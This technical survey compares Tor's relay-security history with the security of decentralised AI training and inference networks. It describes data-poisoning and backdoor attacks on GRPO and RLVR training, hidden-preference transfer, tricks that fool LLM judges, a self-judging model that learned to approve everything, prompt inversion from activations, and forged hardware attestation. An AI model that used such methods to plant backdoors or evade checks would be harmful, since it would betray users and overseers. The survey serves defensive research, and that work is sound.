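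GRPO has no comparable check that covers every token. Some systems reward individual steps, but Blagoev and colleagues point out that even these rewards are based on particular features, not on every word. They consider a reliable score for each token impractical because it would require a model that already does the task well. This gap does more harm in GRPO than in Tor, because a weak Tor test leaves a hostile exit in the network, while under a weak reward the honest nodes' models learn from any text submitted with a right answer.

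Rewarding only the final answer puts little pressure on the reasoning, even without an attacker. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle. On 19 of them, the written reasoning had less influence on the model's answer after training than before. On 17, it became harder for another model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Directly rewarding both qualities fixed this without reducing accuracy. But such a reward would probably not remove a planted phrase, because the rest of the reasoning would still lead to the answer.

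Errors in a reward do the most damage when a model can learn to trigger them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty reward checks. In one, a model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, the check wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A saboteur can therefore do much more damage by attaching the same content to many right answers than by submitting random junk, which usually has little effect.

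### Four attacks on small models

Blagoev and colleagues tested such attacks at Gensyn and the University of Neuchâtel in November 2025. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models to solve school mathematics problems, some in words and others by writing short programs. One node in four was hostile. Each round used 32 questions with 12 answers each, and they repeated every 100-round experiment five times.

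The attacks were meant to make the honest models insert the irrelevant phrase "Hail to the Thief", calculate that 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 equals 5, load a code library that an attacker might control, or write needlessly long answers.

| Aim | Effect on honest models without a defence | Likelihood check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant phrase | In nearly 100% of answers within 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
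| False arithmetic | Success rate of about 90% | Did not stop it | Models learned it, then unlearned it after about round 50 |
| Unsafe code import | In more than 50% of programs | Stopped it | Stopped it, but accounts conflict |
| Needless length | Answers more than twice as long | No effect | No effect |

The figure for false arithmetic counts only sums that came to 5. Some models instead wrote that 2 + 2 made 3, which was also wrong but didn't count as a success for the attacker. The honest models also got far fewer final answers right on questions that involved these sums. The code attack had the lowest success rate, partly because the models often solved a problem without using the attacker's library.

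A 3-billion-parameter model resisted most of the attacks for longer, but more than half of its answers still contained the phrase after 20 rounds. The length attack worked better on it than on the smaller model. When each node chose its own questions, the arithmetic attack weakened only slightly as the share of hostile nodes fell.

Hiding the correct answers from the nodes didn't stop the attack, because a hostile node could usually work them out. Adding a penalty to GRPO that keeps a model close to its starting point barely slowed the spread of the phrase and made honest learning worse. Blagoev and colleagues also advise against discarding answers with unusual rewards, because correct answers can be rare early in training and the models need them to improve.

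### Checking how likely each token was

The first of the two defences that Blagoev and colleagues tested needs every node to have the same model. A node runs each answer it receives through its own copy in a single pass and checks whether every token was among the 50 that the model rated most likely at that point. Honest nodes choose only from those 50, so a token outside them shows that the sender broke this rule.

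This stopped the phrase and the code import completely. It missed most of the false arithmetic because "5" is a fairly likely continuation of "2 + 2 =", even for a model that usually gets the sum right. In their summary on Gensyn's blog, Blagoev and colleagues report that it caught roughly 20% of the false sums. A stricter limit would catch more of them but would also reject honest answers that contain an unlikely word.

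The check also can't stop needlessly long answers, because the trained model itself wrote the ones in the experiment. Every token was plausible and the final answers were correct. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a maximum length for each type of task, which would stop the worst cases but could also cut off honest answers to hard questions.

If nodes run different models, the check is no longer useful. A sentence that one model would almost never write may be common for another, so a node would need a copy of the sender's model to judge it. In a swarm of 1,000 nodes with different 1.5-billion-parameter models, each node would have to store about 3 terabytes of other nodes' weights, which would change after every round. This was an obstacle for Gensyn's swarms, whose members ran different models.

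Fingerprints of a model's internal values don't solve the problem either. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) describes grail, a live network in which anonymous nodes write rollouts for one central trainer. Validators check a 4-byte fingerprint for each token, and Miahi and Belilovsky write that this prevents nodes from submitting work from an outdated or altered model. But this kind of check has the same gap as TOPLOC, so a poisoned answer that the model never wrote could pass.

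The shared random seed that Karvonen and colleagues propose would close much of this gap. The validator measures how far the node's chosen token scores below the one the seed should have produced. Rounding errors normally swap only tokens that were nearly tied, so an honest node's score differences are small, while a planted phrase would produce large ones. A false sum would usually stand out too, because if the model gives "5" a 1% chance, an honest node's random numbers will select it only about once in 100 times.

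Agreed seeds would also prevent a node from writing many answers and submitting the longest, since only one answer would match its seed. Blagoev and colleagues argue that combining seeds with exactly reproducible arithmetic could be a perfect defence for nodes with the same model, but they didn't test it. Such arithmetic, which Gensyn's RepOps library provides, would slow the nodes down.

### Asking a judge model

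The other defence uses a separate language model to check that each answer is correct and free of irrelevant or malicious content. If an answer fails the check, its reward becomes zero. This works whether or not the nodes share a model.

Setting a rejected answer's reward to zero is better than deleting the answer. In the earlier example, if the judge rejects the three poisoned answers, only three of the 12 earn a reward. Each honest correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each poisoned one has about −0.6, so training pushes the models away from the phrase.

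Blagoev and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter judge and compared it with other versions on a separate set of answers:

| Judge | Accepted answers with the phrase | Accepted answers with false sums | Accepted good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, with written criticism | 3.75% | 1.54% | 74.75% |
| 14B, verdict only | 86% | 19.44% | 95% |
| 7B, with written criticism | 38% | 7.4% | 83.2% |
| 32B, with written criticism | 37% | 1.23% | 96% |

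Making the judge write out its criticism before its verdict helped a lot. The larger judge was better at spotting false sums but often failed to mention the phrase, so a bigger judge isn't necessarily safer. The 14B judge was the best at catching the phrase, but it rejected a quarter of the good answers. Random mistakes like these should mostly slow learning down, but if the judge consistently rejects an unusual, valid style of solution, the models will learn to avoid that style.

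Even with this judge, the models learned the false arithmetic for about the first 50 rounds. This may be partly because the models get few answers right early on, so a poisoned answer that gets past the judge can be the only one in its group of 12 to earn a reward. Its advantage is then about 3.3, compared with 1 in the earlier example. Later the honest models probably unlearned the false sum because it usually led them to a wrong final answer, which earned no reward.

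It is unclear how well the judge works on code. The research paper reports that the judge stopped the unsafe import completely, but the researchers write on Gensyn's blog that they did not manage to use it successfully on coding tasks. A network that trains on code should test its own judge before relying on it.

A judge also takes a lot of computation. The 14B judge is about nine times the size of the models in the experiment, and it has to read every answer and write a criticism. With four nodes, each node would have to judge 288 answers from the others every round. One shared judge would avoid the repetition, but everyone would have to trust whoever ran it. Using the trained model as its own judge failed because it learned to approve everything.

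None of the attacks in these experiments tried to fool the defences. Gupta and Joshi describe work in which language models used as judges approved a response that consisted only of a colon. Across several such tricks, Llama-3-70B gave false approvals 80.6% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 did so 6.0% of the time. Having several judges vote helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study, the votes of nine leading models were worth about as much as two independent votes.

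### Poisoned questions, innocent-looking answers and earlier stages

Later work shows that inspecting answers one at a time can miss an attack. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the questions, leaving the answers and the reward program unchanged. They added 200 poisoned questions to about 8,000 mathematics problems and trained Llama 3 8B on the mixture. When the trigger was present, the model complied with 75.7% of harmful requests, compared with 10.7% after clean training. Its mathematics score was almost the same in both cases.

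The experiment used one training set on trusted machines, so it doesn't show what a single hostile node could do. But it is a good reason not to let nodes supply their own questions, which Gensyn's design allows. INTELLECT-2's fixed prompts avoid this problem as long as the central question set is clean.

Poisoned answers can also look harmless to a judge that knows how the attack works. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a model with a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, wrote short answers to ordinary questions. The researchers removed every visible sign of the preference, but other models still picked it up from the remaining text. The attack survived 11 defences, including such a judge and a model that reworded every answer.

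That is a serious problem for text filters, but it may matter less for GRPO. Draganov and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, mostly on data in which every answer was poisoned. The effect depended on the share of poisoned answers and was strongest with open-ended questions. A network that has a minority of hostile nodes and trains on mathematics problems is probably less exposed than one that trains on creative writing.

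Testing each stage of training separately can be misleading. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted a backdoor while teaching a model to follow instructions, then trained it on pairs of answers marked better and worse. Clean pairs suppressed the backdoor almost entirely, even when 4% of the safety examples in the first stage were poisoned. But poisoning 0.5% of those examples and 1% of the pairs made the backdoor work every time.

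Sanderson and colleagues did not test GRPO, because on trusted machines it uses no outside ratings that an attacker could poison. With untrusted nodes, hostile rollouts might revive a backdoor left dormant by an earlier stage, though nobody seems to have tried this. A network that lets strangers both pre-train and fine-tune its model should therefore test the finished model, even if every stage passed its own checks, but such tests are unreliable. Draganov and colleagues' audits of finished models sometimes detected the hidden preference, but did worse when it appeared only after a password.

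## Limiting what nodes can read

A node that copies every prompt but answers honestly passes every check on its answers, because copying doesn't change the output. A Tor relay can likewise record traffic without altering it. A user can examine a doctored answer, but the only trace of copying is a file on the node's own disk. Even a zero-knowledge proof that the node ran the right model doesn't stop it from reading the prompt.

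A network can plant decoy passwords and watch for anyone using them, but this will never detect a spy who only collects data. The safer approach is to give each node as little data worth reading as possible.

### Traffic confirmation

Tor's layers of encryption keep any one relay from linking a user to a website, but they don't hide the timing and volume of the traffic, which every relay on the path can observe.

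Suppose a Tor user opens a news page. The guard passes on a short request and then, a moment later, 1.8 MB of data in five bursts. At almost the same time, an exit fetches 1.8 MB from a news site in five bursts. Thousands of other people are loading pages at that moment, but few produce the same pattern, and after a few more pages the match is close to certain. An operator who runs both relays can find the match by comparing their records, without altering any traffic. Tor's developers call this *traffic confirmation*.

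Delaying traffic or padding it with dummy data would blur the patterns, but it would also slow browsing or use bandwidth that volunteers donate. lunar (2014), in *Tor Weekly News*, calls traffic confirmation a known weakness of anonymity systems with short delays. Tor still has no complete defence against it.

### The 2014 attack on Tor

On 30 January 2014, about 115 fast relays joined Tor. Their addresses fell within two /16 blocks, the fewest an attacker needs to get two relays onto one path. They came to hold 6.4% of guard capacity. According to the Tor Project's advisory, a scanner flagged the group when it joined, but the staff decided it was too small a part of the network to act on. They removed the relays on 4 July, after learning what the relays were doing.

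The attackers targeted people who ran or visited hidden services, which are sites that users can reach only through Tor and whose location Tor conceals. To find one, the user's software requests a short file of connection instructions from a relay that serves as a directory. The directory relay's operator can tell which service the user is looking for, and the guard's operator can tell who the user is, but neither knows both. The attackers ran relays in both positions and needed a way to link the two pieces of information.

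The attackers sent a signal through the message headers. Tor's messages carry one of two labels, "relay" or "relay early", which every relay on the path can read. Tor uses the second label to stop people from building extremely long paths, so it limited how many "relay early" messages could travel away from the user. It had no limit in the other direction, where honest relays never sent any. The attackers' directory relays sent back a sequence of the two labels that encoded the name of the hidden service. If the guard on that path also belonged to the attackers, it decoded the name and matched it to the user's internet address.

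This let the attackers learn that someone had looked up a particular service, though probably not whether that person then visited it. They probably also tried to identify the people who published these files, which would have revealed where the services were. The Tor Project found no exit relays in the group, so ordinary web browsing was a less likely target. The project advised everyone who had run or visited a hidden service between early February and 4 July to assume that the attack had affected them.

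The attackers also exposed users to other people by sending the actual name. Any other guard's operator could read it, and so could anyone who had recorded the traffic and later broke the encryption between relays. The attackers could have prevented this by sending a random number and keeping a private list of what each number meant.

The Tor Project suspected researchers whose talk at the Black Hat security conference had just been cancelled. The attack was almost certainly the Carnegie Mellon operation that helped the FBI. A commenter on the advisory estimated that the servers cost about $17,000 for the five months.

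| What Tor did in 2014 | What remained open |
|---|---|
| Removed the relays | Whether there were others, and what data the attackers kept |
| Stopped relays from passing "relay early" messages towards users, and added a warning to users' logs | Matching timing and volume, which needs no such signal |
| Prepared to move users from three guards to one | Users whose only guard is hostile |

The new limit on "relay early" messages closed only the channel these attackers had used. The Tor Project wrote that plain traffic confirmation would probably have worked just as well.

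### Why a node has to read the prompt

A Tor relay can handle data it cannot read because it only has to pass the data on, but a graphics card running a model has to multiply the numbers that represent the prompt. Methods for computing on encrypted data are extremely slow. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Schatbakhsh, 2026) puts the delay at 14 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, so a 200-token answer would take nearly two days.

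Splitting the model among several nodes could get around this, and work much like Tor, if activations (the numbers passed between layers) were hard to turn back into text. In Petals, a system for running large models on volunteers' machines, the user's own computer converts the prompt into numbers and may also run the first few layers. Strangers run most of the remaining layers and receive only activations.

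### Recovering prompts from activations

Activations are easy to read because each position mostly reflects its own token, so an attacker can recover the tokens more or less one by one. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) illustrate this in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* with two sentences that differ only in the word "dog" or "cat". After the first layer, the activations differ greatly at that word and only slightly at the words that follow.

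An attacker who knows the weights, as anyone can with a public model, can search for text that would produce the activations their node received. An attacker without the weights can join the network as an ordinary user, send their own text, and record which activations reach their node.

| Attacker's position | Model | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Knows all the weights, last of four nodes | Llama-65B | 88.4% |
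| Doesn't know the user's private fine-tuning, last of four nodes | Guanaco-65B | 85.4% |
| Knows only their own part, can send unlimited text | Four models of 0.3 to 3.8 billion parameters | Over 90% |
| Knows only their own part, can send little text | Small models | Over 50% in early layers, far less in later ones |

The first two results come from *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), and the other two from Luo and colleagues. Qu and colleagues simulated the network and tested 150 prompts each from collections of airline reviews, medical records and court cases. The table shows their results for airline reviews. Their attacker recovered about 66% of names and other key terms exactly, so someone reading the recovered text would get the gist and most of the details. The best earlier method had recovered only 22.8%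 of the tokens.

An attacker who can send only a little text needs to send about one token for each entry in the model's vocabulary, or roughly 50,000 tokens for GPT-2. That is about the length of a short novel, so a fee for each query wouldn't deter many attackers.

Sending the activations from a deeper layer doesn't help much either. When Noorbakhsh and colleagues moved the split in a 7-billion-parameter model from layer 4 to layer 16, recovery fell only from 84.7% to 81.1%. Images in prompts are also at risk. *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks* (2026) and *Inverting the Hidden* (2026) describe ways to rebuild them.

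If nodes connect to one another directly, the first outside node receives the activations straight from the user's computer. Its operator therefore has the user's internet address and can also recover most of the prompt. In Tor, an operator needs two relays on the path to learn as much.

### Blurring the activations

Adding random noise to the activations, the obvious defence, damages the answer before it hides the prompt. Qu and colleagues still recovered 79.5% of the tokens at a noise level that badly degraded the model's text. Rounding the activations to 8 bits barely hindered the attack, and rounding them to 4 bits ruined the text.

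Noorbakhsh and colleagues instead insert small trained modules between the layers on the user's device. Each module passes the activations through a bottleneck, which permanently discards part of the information. They prove that a module which only adds a small, predictable correction can't reduce what an attacker could learn, because the attacker can undo the correction. Modules of that kind cut recovery to about 50% for the attacker they were trained against, but a new attacker trained afterwards recovered more than 85%.

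The bottleneck resisted attack better. Against a new attacker, it reduced recovery on a 7-billion-parameter model from around 90% to between 54% and 63%, depending on the kind of text. A summary comparison in the same paper gives 51%, but that figure matches the results for the attacker used in training. The user's device needed less than 9% more time. The loss of quality varied a lot between kinds of text. *Perplexity* (the number of equally likely next tokens that a model is in effect choosing among, so lower is better) rose from about 10 to 12 on court cases and from about 33 to 90 on airline reviews.

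In one example, the attacker recovered the airline's name and most of the reviewer's opinions but got the route wrong. That is an improvement, but few patients would accept a similar leak of their medical records.

That is an improvement, but few patients would accept it for their medical records.

*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement, in which the user's device runs part of the model and a single untrusted server runs the rest. Only that server receives activations, but its operator can still try to read them.

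### Hardware that hides data from its owner

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected area of a chip meant to keep data and code safe from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts whatever it writes to memory, so an operator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine this way, and Nvidia's Confidential Computing extends the protection to the graphics card.

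The user also needs to know that a distant machine really has this protection switched on. *Remote attestation* is meant to prove it:

1. The processor computes a hash of the software that starts in the protected area.
2. It signs a report containing the hash, using a key that only a genuine chip should have and that the chip's maker vouches for.
3. The user's software checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published, agreed software.
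4. If both are right, it encrypts the prompt so that only the software in the protected area can read it.

Anyone can inspect the published software to check that it doesn't save prompts. As long as nobody can get at the chip's secrets, the operator then handles only encrypted data, as a Tor relay does.

### Attacks by someone who can open the server

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on this hardware: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three need physical access to the machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that the first two work only on processors with the older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works with DDR5, which the latest servers use. The attacker must place a small device between a memory module and its slot and control the operating system.

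In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the device for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. These processors encrypt the same data at the same place in memory identically every time, so someone who watches the traffic can recognise repeats and work out a secret from them. The researchers extracted the key that an Intel processor uses to prove it is genuine. The Hacker News (2025) reported that this worked even on fully updated machines.

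With that key, an attacker can sign a report stating that any software is running under full protection. Chuang and colleagues ran AI workloads without protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation. One of their targets was a chat program built with dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala. A user of such a program would see a valid report and send the prompt to a machine that could store it.

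Intel and AMD don't count physical attacks among the threats their products defend against, and Intel has indicated that a software update can't fix the memory encryption. The processors now in use will therefore stay vulnerable.

That position is reasonable for a large data centre, where an attacker would have to get past guards and cameras before opening a server. In an open network, the hostile operator owns the server and can work on it undisturbed at home. Chuang and colleagues point out that many networks adopted this hardware so that users wouldn't have to trust the operator, but its makers don't promise protection against an operator who physically attacks it.

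Opening one machine can also cause damage well beyond it, because its key can sign reports for other machines. Intel's reports include a processor identifier, so a network can at least treat all nodes with the same identifier as one machine.

### How networks responded

The WireTap researchers recommended that networks stop letting anyone join as a trusted node. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reviews what networks did next. Every network that published a response either already controlled who could join or started to, although the hardware was supposed to make such whitelists unnecessary.

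Phala (2025) responded that its service runs only on approved processors in verified data centres, so the attack wasn't feasible. That is the company's own assessment, and it depends on the staff of those data centres. Phala and several other networks back Proof of Cloud, a scheme in which people confirm in person that a particular processor is in a known provider's facility. Checking processors one at a time is slow, and the automated versions weren't running when the Ritual employee wrote.

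*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) describes the underlying problem, which is that attestation shows what code is running but not where. Intel has designed an endorsement that lets a data centre sign for the processors it owns. A dishonest employee could still carry an endorsed server out of the building, and it would keep passing the check until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its records.

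| Network | Protection in 2026 | Whose machines |
|---|---|---|
| Phala | Intel TDX, with Nvidia's protection for graphics cards | Approved processors in known data centres |
| COCOON, from Telegram | Intel TDX | Anyone with a suitable graphics server |
| Chutes | Intel TDX and Nvidia in its highest security mode | Anonymous operators |
| Targon, from Manifold Labs | Intel TDX and Nvidia | Providers' own hardware |
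| Darkbloom | Apple's software protections, without encrypted memory | Owners of Mac computers |

In COCOON, the machine that forwards a prompt and the one that answers it both run in protected areas. Chutes acknowledges that ordinary software isolation doesn't protect users from a hostile machine owner, so its customers should check which mode a model runs in. Manifold Labs presents its design as a cheaper alternative to the big cloud companies. It is unclear whether any of the three now checks where a machine is located, so customers with secrets to protect should ask.

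Requiring a known data centre shifts trust to the company that runs it and to the government that can give that company orders. The Ritual employee notes that American authorities issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters demand records and forbid the recipient to mention the demand. The hardware therefore protects users less against a government than against thieves.

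### What to send, and to whom

Qu and colleagues recommend that developers of split-model systems warn users against putting sensitive information in prompts. Passwords, access keys and account numbers are the easiest to leave out because a model rarely needs them. Users can also replace names with placeholders on their own computer and put the real names back into the answer. Neither precaution helps when the question itself is secret, such as one about an unpublished invention. For such questions, a smaller model on the user's own machine is safer, though its answers may be worse.

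Everything else should go to as few operators as possible, for the same reason that Tor users keep one guard. This conflicts with checking answers on several nodes, which lets a single honest node expose a wrong answer but also lets any hostile one leak the prompt. If 10% of nodes are hostile, and one node writes an answer that five others verify, the chance that at least one of the six is hostile is 47% (1 − 0.9⁶), compared with 10% for a single node. A network can reduce this exposure by checking only a small random sample of answers, or by testing nodes with harmless prompts of its own.

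A forwarding server between the user and the first outside node also helps by hiding the user's internet address. The node's operator then can't learn who sent the prompt, unless the prompt itself reveals it. The server should handle only encrypted data, and someone other than the node's operator should run it.

A network should also protect its nodes' addresses. An operator who knows the other nodes' addresses can flood a competitor's home connection or look for machines to break into. Tor has to publish most of its relays' addresses because users' software needs them to build paths. An AI network can instead place forwarding servers between its nodes, though this adds some delay. Qu and colleagues cite reports that split models write about five tokens per second. If forwarding added 50 milliseconds to each of four connections, every token would take 0.2 seconds longer, halving the speed.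 Forwarding only the user's own connection would add about 0.05 seconds per token, so a network that would become too slow if it hid everyone's address should start there.

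## Finding hostile operators who pass the checks

To find operators who copy prompts or cheat only one chosen customer, a network has to set traps that look like ordinary work, or notice that nodes with different names behave as if they had one owner. Tor's volunteers and staff have about 20 years' experience with both. Perry, for instance, began developing a scanner for exit relays in 2006.

### Test connections through every exit

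*Spoiled Onions* (Winter and Lindskog, 2014) describes exitmap, a program that searches for Tor exits that tamper with traffic. It downloads the current list of relays and builds a path to every exit in random order. It contacts a site through each exit, compares the response with a correct one the tester stored in advance, and reports any difference.

For an HTTPS site, exitmap compares the site's certificate, which proves its identity, with a stored copy. For an unencrypted page, it checks whether links to HTTPS addresses have been changed to unencrypted ones. Other modules test DNS, which translates site names into internet addresses, and SSH, a protocol for logging in to a remote server. Each module took under 50 seconds to scan at least 98% of the exits that responded, so one volunteer can scan the whole network several times a week.

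Winter, Köwer and colleagues, in an expanded *Spoiled Onions*, reported 40 exits with problems in seven months. Twenty of these probably belonged to one person or group, because their false certificates all came from the same home-made authority. They also ran the same outdated version of Tor, and all but one were in Russia. Ten of the 40 had problems that weren't attacks. Some operators used a filtering service that blocked pornography or antivirus software that intercepted encrypted e-mail, and others had relays behind a government's censorship. With more modules, Winter and colleagues later found the 251 malicious exits of August 2014 to January 2016.

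Most relays in the Russian group attacked only between 12% and 86% of connections. For a relay that attacks 12% of connections, one test has a 12% chance of exposing it, ten tests have a 72% chance (1 − 0.88¹⁰), and 50 tests have a 99.8% chance. Repeating the test helps only if it visits a site the relay attacks. At some point the group began to single out facebook.com, and tests with other popular sites found nothing. Winter and Lindskog point out that an attacker can narrow an attack as much as they like, while a scanner can't repeatedly visit millions of sites.

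Exitmap also can't show who altered the traffic, because the exit's internet provider could have done it after the traffic left the relay. Winter and Lindskog thought this unlikely for the Russian group, partly because other Russian exits behaved normally and one of the group's relays was in the United States.

### Why a test has to look like a user

An operator who can recognise a test will behave well during it. Exitmap therefore reaches each exit through another relay, as real users' traffic always does. A direct connection would be faster, but the exit could recognise it because it would come from a machine that isn't a Tor relay.

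Malicious exits can also recognize a scanner if every test comes through the tester's own relay, so Winter and Lindskog recommend changing that relay from time to time and having many people run the scanner. They made exitmap's opening message to HTTPS sites match the one Tor's browser sends. SSH tests were harder to disguise, because a session that fetches the server's key and closes after a second doesn't look like normal use. Scanning at full speed can also expose the tests, since colluding exits could notice that they all received the same unusual connection within a minute.

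Anyone can read exitmap's code, including the operators it is meant to catch. According to a reply under the Tor Project's 2020 advisory, the staff also use modules they don't publish. Keeping these private goes against the project's commitment to free software, but attackers would learn from a public list of test sites which ones to leave alone.

### Decoy passwords

Exitmap can't detect an exit that records traffic without changing it. Winter, Köwer and colleagues describe two earlier attempts to catch such exits. In 2008 McCoy and colleagues caught one whose software looked up the names of the computers it was watching, because they ran the server that answered the lookups. An operator can avoid this by turning the lookups off. In 2011 Chakravarty and colleagues sent unique e-mail passwords through all the exits and watched for anyone logging in with them. This caught ten relays in ten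 months.

Winter, Köwer and colleagues used the same idea in HoneyConnector for e-mail and for FTP, an old protocol for transferring files. They sent each pair of user name and password through only one exit, so a later login with that pair identified the exit. They filled the mailboxes with thousands of dummy messages and took passwords from lists that mimic real people's.

In about four months, HoneyConnector sent roughly 54,000 decoy username and password pairs through Tor exits. Someone later tried 128 of them, in 255 login attempts, and those pairs led back to 27 exits. Half of the attempts came within 48 hours. The quickest came after just over three minutes and the slowest after 63 days, so a decoy has to stay active for months. Only two exits appeared in both HoneyConnector's results and exitmap's, which is a good reason to run both kinds of test.

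An operator who wants to know who visits a site, and has no interest in anyone's mailbox, won't touch the password.

### Relays that resemble one another

Winter and colleagues built Sybilhunter to look for relays that seem to have the same owner. It searches the public archive of Tor's hourly relay lists and does not examine traffic. They ran it on the lists from October 2007 to January 2016.

One method looks for sudden arrivals. The Tor Project already had a script that sent an alert when an hourly list contained 50 or more relays that no earlier list had contained. The typical number is six. Over the nine years the script would have sent 47 alerts, and all of them seem to have been worth investigating. Sybilhunter uses a more flexible measure:

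arrival rate = relays in this list but not the previous one / relays in this list

If 140 of the 7,000 relays in a list weren't in the previous one, the rate of new relays is 0.02. A similar rate measures departures. Averaging over several hours makes slower changes visible, and separate rates for exits or guards can reveal changes that don't show in the total. At a threshold of about 0.012, the records for 2015 gave 181 alerts, or roughly one every two days. Winter and colleagues couldn't say how many were false, because nobody has a complete list of the hostile relays.

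Sybilhunter also compares uptime. It records the hours each relay was online during a month as a row, then places similar rows next to each other. An operator who restarts 100 relays at once leaves 100 matching rows. In December 2014 someone started 4,615 relays in Google's cloud. They appeared as a large block, but they were easy to notice without Sybilhunter, and the directory authorities rejected them within about ten hours.

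Another method starts from one known hostile relay and looks for similar ones. It joins the relay's name, address, port and other settings into a string, then counts the fewest edits needed to turn that string into another relay's. When Winter and colleagues tested it on declared families, two-thirds of the searches found every member. For groups of malicious exits, no search found every member, and most found between 30% and 60%. Hostile operators, unlike honest ones, have a reason to vary their settings.

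Sybilhunter missed six of the 20 groups that Winter and colleagues describe, and only exitmap caught them. Three of the six redirected visitors to fake copies of Bitcoin sites. The relays in these three groups had joined gradually and had so little in common that only their identical attack linked them.

Other groups of relays were clearly related, but their purpose was unclear. If the authorities leave such a group in place, they may be allowing an undetected attack, but if they remove it, the network may lose honest bandwidth. Winter and colleagues look for further clues, such as false information in a relay's description, unusual software, or a hosting company known for ignoring complaints.

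### The exit campaign of 2020 and 2021

When someone types a site's name without "https", the browser may first send an unencrypted request. The site normally replies by redirecting the browser to its encrypted version. In May 2020 the Tor Project found a group of exits that blocked this redirection for a few cryptocurrency sites. Each exit opened its own encrypted connection to the site and passed the pages to the user unencrypted. The site received a normal encrypted connection, and the only sign for the user was a missing lock icon. According to The Record, the attacker probably replaced the cryptocurrency addresses in the pages so that payments went to the attacker.

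The first group offered about 23% of Tor's exit capacity. The Hacker News (2021) reported that the attacker ran 380 relays at its peak in 2020. After the authorities removed the first group, the Tor Project found another in June with about 19%. Few people were available to look for more. The Tor Project had laid off a third of its staff in April because the pandemic had cut its funding, and had moved its network health team to other work.

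In August 2020 nusenu wrote that several indicators suggested the attacker still held more than 10% of exit capacity. Roger Dingledine replied in the thread *How Malicious Tor Relays are Exploiting Users in 2020 (Part I)* that nobody, to his knowledge, had shown the project any relays that were attacking users at that time. Both may have been right, because relays can look related to known attackers for months before anyone catches them attacking, and an exit that targets a few sites may never attack a tester.

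By early 2021 the attacker had twice controlled more than a quarter of Tor's exit capacity, with a peak of 27% in February. The Record attributes this mainly to the attacker's patience in adding relays gradually. Adding ten relays a day would produce 300 in a month without triggering an alarm set at 50 new relays an hour.

In early May 2021 the attacker gave up on this tactic and tried to bring back all the servers at once. The number of exits jumped from about 1,500 to more than 2,500, and the Tor Project noticed within a day. Nusenu estimated that the attacker still had 4% to 6% of exit capacity even after the removal.

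The Tor Project's advisory describes a proposal to limit the share of traffic that relays with unknown operators can carry, so that known operators always handle at least half of it, or three-quarters. This would have capped the attacker's share without proof that any particular relay was hostile, but it would also have capped honest newcomers. Dingledine's similar long-term answer was a community of operators who know one another, which takes effort to build and is also hard for an attacker to infiltrate.

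### KAX17

KAX17 is nusenu's name for an operator who ran Tor relays for years without any known tampering. According to The Record's *A mysterious threat actor is running hundreds of malicious Tor relays*, nusenu noticed a pattern of relays without contact details in 2019 and traced it back to 2017. At its peak, KAX17 ran more than 900 of Tor's 9,000 to 10,000 relays, using the networks of more than 50 hosting and internet companies.

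At one point a Tor user had a 16% chance of getting a KAX17 relay as guard, a 35% chance of getting one as middle relay and up to a 5% chance of getting one as exit. With those shares, nearly half of all paths would have included at least one KAX17 relay (1 − 0.84 × 0.65 × 0.95 ≈ 48%). About 0.8% would have had one as both guard and exit, and all of those paths would have been built by the 16% of users with a KAX17 guard.

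Most hostile operators prefer exits, where they can alter traffic, but KAX17 ran mostly guard and middle relays, which suggests that it wanted to identify Tor users or locate hidden services. nusenu doubts that it was academic research, since researchers don't usually replace relays after a removal or run so many for so long. In its early years the operator listed an e-mail address on some relays, and it later used the same address on Tor's mailing list to argue against removing such relays. Nobody has publicly identified the operator.

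nusenu (2024) noted that a report about German police locating the entry relays of hidden services covered mid-2019 to mid-2021, when KAX17 was active, but added "maybe, maybe not". The dates are the only evidence of a link.

gk (2022), in *Malicious relays and the health of the Tor network*, gives the Tor Project's account of the discovery. In December 2020 the staff saw that dozens of relays appeared at midnight on the first day of each month and then slowly vanished. They suspected a bug in the part of Tor's software that lets relays go to sleep. In September 2021 they noticed new relays with no contact details or family declaration that seemed to have one operator. The authorities rejected them, and similar ones kept arriving. At the end of October an anonymous user sent a tip that led the staff to KAX17. After they began watching the group closely, both the monthly spikes and the flood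 of new relays stopped, so gk concluded that KAX17 was probably behind them too.

gk gives several reasons why this took so long. The project had put too little work into its detection tools and hadn't watched the network closely enough to know which tools were missing. Volunteers, staff and directory authorities sometimes didn't trust one another, which slowed the removal of bad relays. Above all, the organisation lacked the people and money for this work. Its *Sponsor 112* project later set out to fill part of the gap with tools that recognise groups of relays as they join, as the Tor Project's *Sponsor 112* page explains.

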